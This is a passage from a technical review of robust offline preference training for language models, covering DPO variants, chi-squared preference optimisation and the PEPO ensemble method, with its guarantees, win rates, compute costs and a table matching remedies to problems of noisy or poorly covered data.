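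In a second task, language models designed reward functions for a public health programme. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO beat the dataset's reward functions in 63.9% of comparisons, and DPO beat them in 45.0%. Without noise, the figures were 35.3% for DPO-PRO and 55.0% for DPO. Noise should not make a method almost twice as successful, so the results probably vary a lot for other reasons.

### Penalising poorly supported responses

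A second group of remedies is meant to stop the policy from moving to responses about which the data provides little information. The robust DPO of Ahmed and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) can apply the uncertainty penalty described earlier to a finished DPO policy without retraining it. In a simulated grid world with safe and risky actions, the penalty raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%.

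The evidence from language models is much weaker. On Anthropic's dialogues, a version of the method left the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 58% (confidence interval 48% to about 67%). The average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1. A cautious method should shrink this gap, as this one did in the grid world, so the result doesn't show that the method works as intended on text.

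Huang, Zhan and colleagues criticised KL regularisation and proposed chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which changes the penalty on distance from the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, where $z$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. χPO uses $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily.

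The difference is greatest for rare responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.1%, a lucky comparison puts its estimated reward 4 above that of every other response, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The KL-regularised optimum raises its probability to 75%, while the chi-squared optimum raises it to only 0.7%. Chi-squared regularisation limits the increase just as much when the response really is that good.

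Adding a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_c \mid x)$, to the DPO loss rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high absolute probability. In the earlier table of two policies for A and B, the policy that almost never gave A had the lower DPO loss. With $\lambda = 0.005$, its total loss rises to 0.046, while the policy that nearly always gives A has a loss of about 0.005. The term corrects that ranking, but it sets no finite target for the margin, and on a flipped pair it makes the worse response more probable.

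The guarantees for both methods depend on how well the data covers a good policy, rather than every possible policy. But Barla and colleagues explain that these guarantees require knowing the distribution that produced the responses, or having a baseline policy that the data covers well. Developers often have neither when they reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models.

Barla and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses. The best one made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference policy. χPO treated it as poorly supported and chose a worse response that was common under the reference. When the reference didn't generate the data, a remedy based on distance from the reference doesn't measure how well the data support a response.

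### PEPO: agreement among several policies

PEPO avoids this dependence by training policies on separate parts of the data and using, for each response, the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Its loss adds a small constant to DPO's margin, so each policy needs a slightly smaller margin to fit a label. A correction then puts the policies on a common scale for each prompt.

Suppose one policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If we ignore the correction, the lower probabilities for each response are 50%, 10% and 10%. These add up to 70%, so rescaling them to total 100% gives about 71%, 14% and 14%. The third response falls from 40% under the second policy to 14% because the first policy gives it only 10%.

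One can't compute this rescaling for text because it requires a sum over all possible responses. Barla and colleagues instead sample a response from one policy, then divide the lowest probability any policy gives that response by the probability the sampled policy gives it. They accept the response with the resulting probability. In the example, they would accept 70% of samples, and this share falls as the policies disagree more. A faster version takes the lowest probability for each next token and rescales over the vocabulary, which is even more pessimistic.

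#### The guarantee and its limits

The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy $\pi^*$. How well the data covers that policy is measured by

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that makes up half of the data, $C^*$ is 2. If that response makes up only 0.1% of the data, $C^*$ is 1,000. Leaving out logarithmic factors, PEPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is with high probability at most of the order of

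$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible responses. PEPO therefore competes with any policy that the data covers well. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy, so a single rare response can make it useless.

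The theorem applies only to the tabular setting, in which each response to each prompt has its own separate probability, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another. With 1,000 possible responses, $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ is a million, and the number of possible texts is far larger. The proof also divides repeated comparisons of the same two responses evenly among the parts, but most preference datasets compare each pair only once.

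For one prompt with 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 policies. In a simulation with the same number of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues got the best results with only three. The theorem explains why taking the lowest probability can help, but it doesn't predict how much PEPO will improve a language model.

#### Win rates and ensemble size

For the language models, Barla and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on UltraFeedback and used the token-level version of PEPO. Llama 3 70B judged responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The table shows each method's best-epoch win rate against the starting model, with standard errors.

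| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

The standard errors reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs, because every experiment used the same seed. If runs varied as much as those of Luo and colleagues, with a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, PEPO's lead over χPO would fall just short of significance on each model. The two leads together would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison also doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantees of χPO and the supervised term, because UltraFeedback's responses came from many other models.

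Selecting the best epoch probably understates one of PEPO's advantages. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. Developers can't easily stop DPO at its peak, because its best checkpoints had a higher validation loss than some worse ones.

Three policies were enough to prevent the drop on Llama, and two were enough on Mistral and Zephyr, which both have 7 billion parameters. Larger ensembles did worse on Mistral and Zephyr because each policy learned from less data. In an ensemble of reward models, by contrast, every member can train on the full dataset if the members vary in other ways.

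#### Costs and blind spots

Training PEPO takes about as much computation as training DPO, since each policy processes only its own part of the data. With four GPUs in parallel, an epoch on the Llama model took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6.

The extra computation comes when the model generates text, because every token requires a pass through each member of the ensemble. Evaluating the token-level version on AlpacaEval 2 took about 1.25 hours on one A100 GPU. Exact sampling took about 80 hours because it rejected almost every response after several epochs. A milder rule, based on the average probability minus a small multiple of the standard deviation, reduced this to about 4 hours.

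Reward distillation instead adds compute before deployment. By the earlier formula, training five reward models of the policy's size for one pass and scoring the data takes 40 operations per parameter for each token in the dataset. A PEPO ensemble of three takes 4 extra operations per parameter for each token it generates. PEPO therefore uses more extra compute once it has generated over ten times as many tokens as the dataset contains, which a widely used model would soon do.

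PEPO also produces a rule for combining policies rather than a single trained checkpoint. Barla and colleagues consider PEPO suitable for the last step of a training pipeline but not for an intermediate one. Developers could train one model on PEPO's responses, but the guarantee wouldn't cover that model.

Barla and colleagues did not test PEPO on flipped labels, and its rule should protect against only some of their effects. A flipped pair appears in just one part of the data. If the policy trained on that part learns to give the bad response too high a probability, the other policies keep the combined probability low. But if it also learns to give the good response a low probability, the combined probability of that response will be low too, however likely the other policies make it. The rule also cannot remove a bias that every part of the data shares.

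### What published recipes do

Offline preference training is no longer the centre of post-training research. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert compares the excitement about DPO methods in 2024 with that about reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. This comparison describes researchers' attention and doesn't mean that developers stopped using DPO.

Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were still trained with an offline preference stage. Each pair contained one response from a large Qwen model and one from a much smaller Qwen model. The larger model's response is always labelled as preferred, so no reward model has to score the pair. This takes fewer resources than any of the methods above, but it assumes that the larger model's response is better. When it isn't, the label is wrong, and the policy may also learn to copy habits of the larger model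 that are unrelated to quality.

Some recipes also use reward scores. NVIDIA, for example, used RPO to train Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. Developers of leading commercial models seldom describe their preference data in enough detail to show how common such recipes are.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

If many pairs concern the same broad quality and their errors are random, plain DPO may be good enough. Im and Li's theorem, which supports this conclusion, also covers IPO. Changing the loss matters most when there is little evidence about each response, but the simpler corrections then also have the least information to use.

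A reward model is worth training when it adds evidence that the policy's own preference pairs lack, for instance from a stronger base model or cleaner preference data elsewhere. A developer without such evidence can sensibly start by checking a few hundred labels by hand, which can show whether the errors are random or biased in one direction.

In the table, "experiment" means researchers tested the remedy on that kind of problem, and "argument" means the match follows only from how the method works.

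| Problem | Remedy without a new reward model | Basis | Remedy with reward models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | rDPO, Dr.DPO or PACMR-DPO | Experiment | d-DPO, with the rDPO correction in the reward model's loss | Argument; experiment for the correction in online training |
| Near-ties | A DPO loss that allows for ties, such as PLC-DPO | Experiment | d-DPO, or DPO-PRO with reward scores | Argument |
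| Known bias | Balance the pairs, or relabel them if the labels are wrong | Argument | e-DPO with reward models that vary in that bias | Experiment, for length skew only |
| Unknown bias | Check a small, varied sample by hand | Argument | Compare labels with reward models trained on other data | Argument |
| Poor coverage | χPO if the reference policy generated the data, otherwise PEPO | Experiment, plus theorems under strict assumptions | Generate new responses and let a reward model rank them | Experiment with one small model |
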